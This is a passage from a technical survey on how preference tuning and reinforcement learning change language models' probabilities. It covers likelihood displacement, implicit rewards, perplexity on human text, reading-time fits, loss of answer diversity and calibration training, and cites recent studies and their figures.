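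Reports of displacement don't all measure the same thing. *ACPO* (2026), on models that take images as well as text, reports that during DPO the preferred answers' implicit reward ($\beta$ times the log-ratio) rose early, then fell to about +2, while the rejected answers' fell to −25. At +2, the preferred answers were still more likely than under the reference model. If training began from the reference model, this would not count as displacement under the definition of Razin, Malladi and colleagues, which compares the end of training with the start.

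Reinforcement learning can have the same problem, because GRPO also lowers the probability of answers scored as wrong. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the log-probabilities of some correct answers fell or barely rose. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. It attributes the problem to wrong answers that resemble correct ones and to wrong answers that were already unlikely, which receive disproportionately large updates.

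### Credit for single tokens

An answer's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that at the optimum, when the reward comes only at the end of an answer, $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio equals the soft value after the token minus the soft value before it. A positive log-ratio means that the token improved the answer's prospects.

In the earlier example of a solution that begins with "Let" or "Since", the soft value was 0.79 before the first word, 0.95 after "Let" and 0.54 after "Since". "Let" therefore gets a credit of 0.17 and "Since" gets −0.25. If a solution that begins with "Let" turns out wrong, its credits must sum to −0.79, so those of the later tokens sum to −0.95. Most of the negative credit falls where the chance of success dropped, even though the reward was assigned only to the whole answer.

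Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested this on a model trained on comparisons of whole summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios differed at the wrong words and stayed similar elsewhere. They present this as a qualitative sign that needs a larger study.

The training data constrain the log-ratios of single tokens only loosely. Each pair of answers fixes only the difference between the two answers' summed log-ratios, and many different token values give the same sums. The probability of every token would follow only if the log-ratio were right for every possible answer. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) objects for this reason to methods that fit log-ratios to whole answers and then use them to score partial ones. *Se-DPO* (2026) found limited overlap between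 the tokens with the largest log-ratios at earlier training checkpoints and those at the final one.

Token credits can still be useful. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained a model only on whether final answers were right, then used its log-ratios to score individual steps. These scores outperformed other step-scoring methods on MATH, a set of competition problems. The result supports summing log-ratios over a reasoning step, which averages out some noise, more than it supports interpreting the log-ratio of a single token.

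### Log-ratios as a reward on new answers

If the log-ratio measures reward, it should also correctly rank answers that were not in the training pairs. Researchers usually compare it with an explicit reward model, which computes a score from the hidden embedding of the whole answer. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on the same preferences. The two were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons between them, although the log-ratio's accuracy was on average 3% lower and at worst 7% lower.

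Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a much larger failure when only the wording changed. They trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The log-ratios ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing. Raising the probability of one way to agree can lower the probability of other ways to agree, and lowering the probability of one way to disagree can raise the probability of other ways to disagree, so the ranking of the paraphrases reverses.

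With ordinary preference data, the results depended on how the test answers differed from the training pairs. Mean accuracies across six models were:

| Training data | Test answers | Explicit reward model | Log-ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | Same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
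| Mathematics | Same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics answers | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The log-ratio's weakness is its sensitivity to exact wording. It isn't simply a worse reward model, since it did better when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Neither method did much better than guessing when trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code. The data may also explain some of the failure, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that pairs without any high-reward answers may not determine the reward of such answers.

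A log-ratio can also be informative when the probability itself is almost useless. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The log-ratio was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never generated a valid route. This can happen because multiplying a tiny probability by ten adds 2.3 nats to the log-ratio even though the probability is still tiny.

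The reward formula also applies to reinforcement learning, since DPO and RLHF share the same optimum. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the log-ratio between a model after reinforcement learning and the same model before it as a reward for training another model. The earlier model has to be the one that reinforcement learning started from, because a ratio to the base model would also include everything SFT changed.

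How much of such a ratio reflects reward depends on how close training came to the optimum. *PoEM* (2026) provides a test with ten models, each trained on a different reward. At the exact optimum, a model's log-ratios and rewards would be the same up to scale after subtracting each prompt's average. Nine models' log-ratios would then predict the tenth's exactly as well as their rewards predict its reward. Instead, the log-ratios explained a median of 88% of the variance, while the rewards explained 50%. These models' log-ratios therefore share structure that did not come from the rewards.

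## Whether a tuned model still predicts text written by others

At the optimum of reinforcement learning, tokens that make no difference to the reward keep the probabilities they had before tuning, so a tuned model could in principle predict most human writing as well as its base model does. In practice, the tuned model usually has higher perplexity than the base model on text that neither wrote, though the gap varies a lot between models.

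### Perplexity after tuning

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 with two tuned versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2, and OLMo with its own tuned version. They measured each model's perplexity on nine corpora, which covered web pages, Wikipedia, old and new scientific papers, recent BBC news, instruction data and three sets of chat conversations. The tuned models had consistently higher perplexity than their base models, even on the chat conversations.

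Li and colleagues then trained all the models, base and tuned, on more text from each corpus and measured their predictions again. The tuned models still predicted the text less well than the base models did.

Li and colleagues found that the Chat versions of Llama 2 rank the right token lower, on average, than the base models do. They counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one at the end of a narrative passage. The average rose from 7.62 for the base 7B model to 9.99 for its Chat version, and from 6.18 to 8.64 for the 70B models. A higher temperature can reduce whatever part of a tuned model's higher perplexity may come from overly extreme probabilities, but it can't undo this loss because temperature never changes the ranking. The 70B Chat model still got the last word right almost as often as its base model (66.5% against 67.6%), while the 7B model fell from 68.4%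 to 56.7%.

Newer models show the same effect. In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) measured how well open models compress text. A token with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a model that predicts a text better compresses it into fewer bits. Tuning made models worse at compressing a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers, especially recent models such as Qwen3. Yuan and colleagues blame advanced reinforcement learning, but they compared finished models with base models, so they can't separate its effect from that of SFT.

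The most useful case is Seed-OSS-36B, because its developer released a base model trained without instruction data as well as the standard base model and the Instruct version. The scores combine compression with the amount of computation, but the loss can be calculated from them. It is about 2.61 bits per token for both base models (a perplexity of 6.1) and 3.20 for the Instruct version (a perplexity of 9.2), if the Instruct version has the same tokeniser and architecture. Adding instruction data to base training had almost no effect on the loss, while the later tuning reduced the geometric mean probability of the tokens in the test text by about a third.

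Tuning can make a model worse at predicting some kinds of text and better at predicting others. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which searches automatically for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, reports that perplexity rose by more than 4 from Llama-7B to its Chat version and by nearly 3 from OLMo-7B to its DPO version. But the tuned versions were better at predicting conversational phrases and set expressions such as "have a word with". The base Llama was better at source attributions and archival formatting, and the base OLMo at particular names and words, such as "genus" in descriptions of fish.

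### Confidence on the model's own text

Tuned models predict their own output very well. Li and colleagues averaged the probability of the top token over many positions. The average was nearly 0.9 for tuned models on text they had generated, and well below 0.7 for base models on either their own text or human text. Tuned models were much less confident on human text than on their own.

Li and colleagues counted the tokens with a probability above $10^{-8}$ at each position, and on human text the tuned models had slightly more of them than the base models. By this measure, the tuned models were even slightly less certain. But the count describes only the far tail of the distribution. Ten thousand tokens at $10^{-8}$ have a total probability of only 0.0001, so the count is a poor measure of how the model divides probability among the likely tokens.

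The contrast remained when Li and colleagues changed the sampling method. They had generated text with nucleus sampling, which could have exaggerated the contrast because it cuts off the least likely tokens and so makes any model's output more predictable to that model. The base Llama 2 70B was less confident than the tuned version even on text made by always taking its top token. The difference also remained when they adjusted the tuned model's sampling until its text was roughly as varied as the base model's.

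*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) repeated the comparison on 28 newer models. Each model received a published short story up to a certain sentence, wrote a continuation as long as the author's next sentence, and then scored both. The table gives the median ratio of the surprise (negative log-probability) of the author's sentence to that of the model's continuation, for stories from the *New Yorker*.

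| Model | Base | Instruct | Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | – |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | – |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | – |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | – |

A perfect predictor of these stories would have a ratio of about 1, because its own sentences would be as surprising on average as the human-written ones. The base models have ratios of about 2, so they too write more predictably than professional authors do. Tuning raises the ratio in most families, though by less in larger models, and leaves it unchanged in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. The ratio doesn't distinguish between human text becoming less likely under the model and the model's own text becoming more likely, since either can raise it.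 Sui's results therefore confirm the asymmetry in newer models, but are weaker evidence than perplexity that these models predict human text badly.

### Where the distributions differ, token by token

Older research seems to point the other way. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 questions, always taking its top token, and checked how the base model ranked each of those tokens in the same context. The base model also ranked 77.7% of them first and 92.2% in its top three. The rest were mostly words related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". The two models differed less later in an answer, because the text so far already made an assistant's reply the likely continuation. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from the base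 model.

*Nudging* (2024) adds that the two models differ mostly where the base model is uncertain. The base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at 11% of positions, and these included over 80% of the positions where the tuned model's choice fell outside the base model's top three.

These findings are compatible with a large rise in perplexity on human text. Ranks don't measure confidence, so a token whose probability goes from 0.51 in the base model to 0.99 in the tuned one counts as unchanged. The contexts also come from the tuned model's own answers. The base model assigns those answers fairly high probability, but this doesn't imply that the tuned model assigns high probability to human text. Li and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they trained simple linear predictors on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B. The base model's states were better for predicting the tuned model's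 upcoming tokens than the tuned model's states were for predicting the base model's.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes even fewer tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR versions on solutions that the RLVR models wrote to AIME competition problems. One version, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and looser limits on each update. At every position, the paper measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the base and RLVR models' next-token distributions. This divergence averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and runs from 0 to 0.693. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions.

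Where the distributions differed clearly, the RLVR model's top token was still among the base model's top three in over 90% of cases for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. The differences were largest near the start of a solution and rose again slightly near the end. Numerals and operators mostly kept their old probabilities.

The team then swapped tokens between the models to test whether these few positions matter. In one experiment, the base model generated the solution, but the RLVR model supplied the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The other experiment reversed the roles. The table gives the results on AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

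| RLVR model | Main writer | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | RLVR | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | RLVR | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Substituting about 30 base tokens removed the whole benefit of SimpleRL, even though the substituted tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader. The small number of replacements is more informative than the change in accuracy, which is expected because replacing the token wherever two models clearly differ makes one behave much like the other. The experiment doesn't show that the base model could find the good tokens alone, since the RLVR model picked both the positions and the words throughout.

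*The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the ranking method of Lin and colleagues to models tuned with SFT and with GRPO, using reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. After SFT, 78.9% of the tokens the tuned model chose were also the base model's first choice, and 5.5% were outside its top three. After GRPO, the figures were 95.1% and 0.2%. The SFT figures are close to those for Llama 2 Chat in 2023, so findings about "tuned models" from that period may not apply to a model tuned mostly with RLVR. However, all these figures come from text that tuned models wrote, so a small share of changed tokens doesn't guarantee that a model predicts a newspaper article well.

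### Human reading times

People take longer to read words that are hard to predict. Psycholinguists estimate this difficulty with surprisal, a word's negative log-probability under a language model. How well surprisal predicts reading times is another test of whether a model's expectations resemble human ones. Researchers usually predict reading times from word length and frequency, then add surprisal and measure how much the fit improves.

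*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) does this with 26 models, seven of them tuned, on two English datasets. The Dundee Corpus records eye movements, and in the Natural Stories Corpus readers press a key to reveal each word. The table shows the change from base to tuned model for the five pairs with a clear base version. A higher fit means surprisal helps more in predicting reading times.

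| Model | Perplexity, Dundee | Fit, Dundee | Fit, Natural Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 76 → 153 | 10.33 → 8.97 | 6.41 → 7.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75 → 123 | 9.44 → 9.13 | 5.44 → 5.93 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78 → 112 | 8.21 → 8.67 | 4.51 → 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 98 → 132 | 9.08 → 11.18 | 7.61 → 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | 78 → 93 | 8.53 → 9.06 | 5.35 → 5.49 |

Perplexity rose in every pair, but the fit to reading times improved in eight of the ten comparisons. The better fit is weak evidence in favor of tuned models, because base models with worse perplexity also tend to fit reading times better. The smallest GPT-2 has a perplexity of 209 on the Dundee Corpus and a fit of 15.23, which is far above the fit of any Llama 2 model. Large models predict some words much better than people do. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reviews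 work that traces large models' poorer fit mainly to nouns, verbs and other content words, whose surprisal is too low in these models.

A tuned model with a higher perplexity should therefore fit reading times considerably better than its base version. But in 32 of 34 results from Kuribayashi and colleagues, tuned models fit reading times less well than the trend among base models predicts for their perplexity. These results included fits based on the entropy of the next-word distribution. With ordinary entropy in place of surprisal, the fit got worse for all three Llama 2 models on both corpora. So tuning made the models worse at predicting text without making their errors correspondingly more like those of human readers.

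Telling the tuned models to complete the sentence in simple grammar improved some of the entropy results, but 448 of the 468 results with prompts were still below the line. When asked directly to rank words by reading difficulty, the models gave rankings whose correlations with reading times were near zero, compared with 0.16 to 0.32 for surprisal.

Related work suggests that what a model is tuned for matters more than whether it is tuned. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) tuned models directly on reading data and improved the fit to new reading times. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) fine-tuned models on sentences that mislead the reader at first. Surprisal then matched readers' slowdown on new sentences of this kind much better, and it predicted reading times on ordinary text better for every model size tested. General instruction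 tuning, which has no such target, mostly weakened the correlation between surprisal and people's ratings of how novel a metaphor is in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026), although Llama models improved on two of the four datasets.

### Why prediction gets worse

Li and colleagues argue that acting and predicting need different distributions. A model that samples from the full range of human continuations risks an occasional incoherent token, which then becomes part of the context. At a rate of one such token per thousand, 63% of thousand-token answers would contain at least one. Planning also requires a model to predict what it will write later. They propose that tuned models therefore concentrate on a few predictable ways of writing an answer, and they cite long phrases that recur across separate answers to the same prompt as evidence. They suggest that a network of fixed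 size can't both do this and represent everything people might write.

Li and colleagues' probes of the hidden states are consistent with this account, since the tuned model's states predicted its own next few tokens better than the base model's did. But this could also happen because the tuned model's text is more predictable, even if the model doesn't plan ahead, as they partly acknowledge.

Concentration alone, whatever its cause, would produce much of the pattern. In the base-training example, tokens A, B and C followed a context in proportions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A model with matching probabilities has a loss of 0.80 nats on both human text and its own. The overconfident model, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, has a loss of 0.97 nats on human text but only 0.39 on its own. Concentration doesn't explain why tuned models are so much less confident on human text, but reinforcement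 learning trains a model on contexts from its own answers, so it could sharpen the distribution more in those contexts than in others.

The change of format may also contribute to the gap, because a tuned model's input is normally in a chat template and a bare news article is unusual. Format can have large effects. In the experiment by Naous and colleagues on users' messages, the tuned Llama 3 8B had a much lower perplexity than its base version, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found on chat data. But format probably isn't the whole cause. Kuribayashi and colleagues repeated their reading-time test with an explicit instruction to predict the next word and got consistent results. Li and colleagues also trained the tuned models further on plain text, and a gap remained.

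In Li and colleagues' tests, tuned models didn't predict conversations better than base models. This counts somewhat against the idea that tuning simply replaces web text with a narrower corpus of conversations, but the people and models who wrote the test conversations were not necessarily the ones who wrote the tuning data. Seed-OSS provides better evidence, because instruction data did almost no harm when the developer mixed it into base training. The content of such data therefore can't be the main problem, but training on it without enough ordinary text might be.

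That would be a case of forgetting, where training on a new task overwrites what the network learned earlier. Forgetting is consistent with the damaged token rankings. It is also consistent with the gap that remained after further training, since the base models received the same training and started ahead. Li and colleagues say only that the lost ability is not trivial to recover. Showing that a model can't have this ability and also act as an assistant would require much longer training, or a tuning run that mixed in plenty of ordinary text and still lost the ability.

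The two accounts also imply different effects of RLVR. If forgetting is the main cause, RLVR applied directly to a base model should do little harm to its predictions of human text, because it changes so few token probabilities. If the main cause is instead that an agent has to make its own future predictable, the harm should grow as reinforcement learning improves long answers, even without SFT. Yuan and colleagues found that recent models with heavy reinforcement learning lose the most ability to predict human text. This supports the second account, but those models also went through extensive SFT. Measuring perplexity on human text at each stage of one model's tuning would distinguish between the two accounts.

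## Whether the probabilities still reflect the spread of possible answers

Perplexity on human text can't show whether a model divides its probability correctly among several good answers, because each passage contains only one of the continuations its author might have written. Testing this directly requires prompts whose answers have known proportions, which can come from three sources. If a prompt asks for the result of rolling a die, the rules of chance give each face a probability of 1/6. The training corpus would give different proportions if writers mention sixes more often than other rolls. A thousand people asked to imagine a roll would produce a third set. Base training aims at the corpus proportions, so a base model matches the rules of chance or people's answers only as far as the corpus text that follows such prompts does.

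### Random draws

West and Potts asked for random integers from 0 to 10, so each integer should have a probability of exactly 1/11. On a chi-squared measure, the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 were at least roughly ten times as far from this even distribution as the base model. Both the base and tuned versions chose 7 most often, so tuning seems to have amplified a preference the base model already had. The 70B versions were less even than the 8B versions, both before and after tuning.

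When West and Potts asked for ten integers in one reply, all the models came closer to even frequencies, and three of the four tuned 70B versions were more even than the base model. The tuned versions did this largely by avoiding repeats. Ten independent draws from 11 integers contain no repeats only 0.15% of the time, and most often contain three. Both base models also produced three repeats most often, but every tuned version most often produced none. The tuned versions' probabilities therefore depended heavily on the integers they had already written, although the overall frequencies looked nearly random.

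West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek with seven hiding places. The seeker was a program that read the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely place, so its success rate estimates the average probability of the model's top choice.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Seeker wins, 8B | Seeker wins, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly random play | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Base | 33.1% | 24.5% |
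| SFT | 40.9% | 46.9% |
| Meta's tuned release | 56.5% | 69.0% |
| DPO | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 77.6% | 66.8% |

The base models were the hardest to find, but even they gave their most likely hiding place about twice the probability it should have had. They also had the best net scores (wins minus losses) at rock-paper-scissors against a similar opponent.

### Chances stated in the prompt

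In Lovering and colleagues' marble problems, the prompt sets the proportions of two colours. Tuned models gave the two colours more of the total probability than base models did, but divided it badly between them. If the two colours share all the probability, the paper's error score is 1.41 times the error in either colour's probability, so gpt-4o was off by about 0.28 on average. Always choosing the more numerous colour would give an error of 0.33, and always giving that colour a probability of 0.7 would reduce that to 0.11. No tuned model did better than the fixed 0.7 on the marble problems or on similar word problems.

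Most of the error came from overconfidence. The correct marble distributions have an average entropy of 0.81 bits. Across the eight models with both base and tuned versions, tuning lowered entropy by an average of 0.50 bits, to 47% of the correct level. This implies that the base models averaged about 0.88 bits, which is close to correct. However, high entropy doesn't show that a model used the numbers in the prompt, because a model that gave 50/50 probabilities for every problem would also have high entropy.

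The order of the colours in the prompt also affected the answers, though it should be irrelevant. When the prompt listed purple first and white second, gpt-4o-mini gave most of the probability to purple for all 100 pairs of numbers. When white came first, it tended to favour the more numerous colour.

Lovering and colleagues also checked whether the frequency of numbers in web text affects how closely the models match the stated chances. In all eight base models, the marble errors were larger when one of the two numbers was much more common than the other, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.71. For most tuned models the correlation was negative. A simpler explanation may be that small numbers are more common in text than large ones, so a big gap in frequency often means a lopsided bag. A model that stays near 50/50 makes its largest errors on lopsided bags, while a model that favours the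 more numerous colour makes its smallest errors there.

### Diversity at each stage of Olmo 3's tuning

Most everyday prompts don't come with exact proportions, so researchers usually sample several answers and measure how much they differ. Karouzos and colleagues did this for 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. They drew 16 answers per prompt from each checkpoint and removed any reasoning. They then used a sentence-embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, with similar meanings close together. Semantic diversity is the average cosine distance between pairs of these vectors, so it is zero if all 16 answers mean the same thing.

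The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. RL-Zero refers to six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

| Training | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

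The SFT column suggests that the data matter as well as the method. Think's SFT used answers from two teachers and cut diversity to 38% of the base model's level. Instruct's SFT started from the resulting model, used answers from more sources, and raised diversity to 62% of the base level. The same training loss narrowed the distribution in one case and widened it in the other, as expected if an SFT model estimates how its demonstrators answer. However, the two runs began from different models and the Instruct data had no reasoning traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more sources.

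DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues explain this by saying that Think had little diversity left before DPO. But Instruct also lost a larger share of its remaining diversity, 37% against Think's 11%. Either the different preference pairs mattered, or diversity rarely falls below some floor. The two models ended at similar levels, which fits a floor.

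The RL-Zero models may have kept their diversity only because reinforcement learning changed them very little. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, their first answers were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On the same test, the reinforcement learning stage of Instruct removed diversity equal to 37% of the base level. The kind of reward also mattered. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and models rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%.

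Karouzos and colleagues then checked whether writing a chain of thought causes the narrowing by giving the Think models an empty reasoning block, which made them answer directly. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32%, depending on the task, but diversity stayed almost the same. The narrowing is therefore in the model's learned distribution over answers.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes, which add variety because there are many ways to be wrong. To see how much diversity was lost among good answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured it again using only the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of following format instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of the narrowing there removed acceptable alternatives. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 38% on the programming test MBPP. On HumanEval, another programming test, it was under 10%, so nearly all the narrowing came from removing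 errors.

Answers can also differ in wording but have similar content. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. High entropy at individual tokens is therefore weak evidence of a wide range of answers, because the uncertainty may be only about phrasing.

These figures describe text sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which probably exaggerates the difference between the tuned and base models. At that temperature, a 75/25 split becomes 86/14 and a 95/5 split becomes 99.3/0.7, so an already narrow distribution loses proportionally more of its variety. The study shows that tuning reduces the spread of answers, but it has no correct distribution to compare against, so it can't show whether the base model's spread was right.

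### Opinions in a population

For opinion questions, surveys provide a spread of answers to compare with a model's probabilities. An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023), compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups, using a dataset built from US opinion polls called OpinionQA. The models of the time matched the groups poorly, even when prompts steered them towards a particular group. Some models tuned on human feedback leaned left. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups whose views the models reflected worst.

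Preference training can lose a split in opinion even if the raters represent the population perfectly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the best policy gives the majority's answer

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.41/\beta}}$$

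The probability is 0.60 when $\beta = 1$ but 0.98 when $\beta = 0.1$, so 0.98 could mean only that a modest majority of raters preferred the answer.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied what happens when training favours one side of a disagreement. They used CDEval, a set of everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable actions that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each side of six such pairs of values, then tested them on new questions, including some on topics absent from training.

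With SFT, the models favoured the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the training data. This follows from the SFT loss, since all the demonstrations took that side. The models also became harder to steer, which was less expected. At first, they could answer from either side when a prompt described that side and told them to follow it. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. DPO and RLHF had the same effect, which was stronger when the KL penalty was weaker.

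The models had mostly stopped recognising which action matched the requested value, rather than recognising it and choosing the other action. Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% after a few updates, and the models largely kept their trained default. Since the recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts, some of the gain may be ordinary transfer between similar tasks.

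The experiments deliberately used one-sided training, so they don't measure how far the range of answers has narrowed in deployed models. Dierking and colleagues also counted only which side got the higher probability, so a 51/49 split counts the same as a 99/1 split. Their results therefore don't show whether the models' probabilities matched the proportions in any population.

### Causes in the training data

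Narrow demonstrations in the tuning data are one likely reason tuned models give less varied answers. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 for stories and measured the entropy of features such as location, genre and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. In their own SFT experiments, models that predicted held-out tuning data better gave less varied output, as did models trained on more examples. Springer and colleagues conclude that larger models collapse more because they fit the narrow tuning data more closely. If so, the tuned model's probabilities are a good estimate of the spread of answers in its tuning data, which is small.

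Raters may add a second bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people systematically prefer familiar text, so preference data favour typical answers over equally good unusual ones. The formula for the best policy shows how much a small bias of this kind could matter. Suppose the reward is the answer's true quality $r$ plus a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for being likely under the reference model. The best policy is then proportional to

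$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta} \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Without the bonus, two equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would keep those probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the more typical answer's probability rises to 0.69 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 0.01$. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that neither a perfectly accurate model of the raters' preferences nor more preference data would remove this bias.

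A small poetry experiment by West and Potts suggests the same thing. Raters compared short poems on four topics from the base 70B model and two tuned ones, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model won on originality for all four topics and on pleasantness for none. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. With only 15 poems per topic, these results are suggestive at best.

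Neither cause makes collapse inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models give answers more varied than the target on some datasets, and that SFT can bring diversity closer to the target whether it starts too low or too high. This is further evidence that the SFT loss does not inherently favour narrow distributions.

### Training and prompting for the right spread

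If the loss isn't the obstacle, training on data with the right proportions should help. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose et al., 2026) tested this on 12 models, almost all already tuned, with prompts that asked for one number from a named distribution. In one variant, the model trained with the ordinary SFT loss on numbers that a program drew from that distribution, with fresh draws each time a prompt came up.

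The other variant, soft-target training, gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the target is an even distribution over the integers from 1 to 12, written digit by digit. The first token should be "1" with probability 4/12, because 1, 10, 11 and 12 all begin with it. After "1", the stop token and the digits 0, 1 and 2 should each have probability 1/4.

Both fine-tuned versions cut the sampling error by a median factor of two to four, including on 12 families of distributions that were not in the training data. Changing the original model's temperature did not work as well. Even with the best temperature for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results, only one of the 12 original models beat both of its fine-tuned versions.

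Baldelli and colleagues then tried open-ended requests, such as naming a random city. The table shows the effect of soft-target training on five models. Token spread is the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability, and unique answers is the share of different answers in 100 draws. Utility is the NoveltyBench score, which is higher when answers are different and good.

| Model | Token spread | Unique answers | Utility |
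| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.5 → 536 | 11% → 49% | 3.39 → 4.10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.3 → 63 | 6% → 40% | 2.27 → 2.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28 → 289 | 36% → 73% | 3.79 → 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29 → 86 | 36% → 19% | 3.39 → 3.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45 → 711 | 57% → 45% | 2.64 → 1.65 |

Eight of the 12 models improved in unique answers, utility or both, without a clear loss in either, but the last three rows show how the method can fail. Llama-3.2-3B spread its probability over more first tokens yet gave fewer different answers, and GPT-OSS-20B gave more varied but less useful answers. Scores on GSM8K also fell substantially overall, perhaps because the training taught models to give short answers without reasoning.

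The same training lowered or preserved perplexity on ordinary text for 11 of the 12 models. Gemma-3-12B's perplexity fell from 56.6 to 36.3, although the training data contained only random numbers. This suggests that some of the tuned models' poor prediction of human text comes from overconfidence that a little training can reduce, rather than from lost knowledge.

Springer and colleagues separate what an answer is about from how the model writes it. If $z$ is a short description of the content, the probability of an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

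$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x) \, P(y \mid x, z)$$

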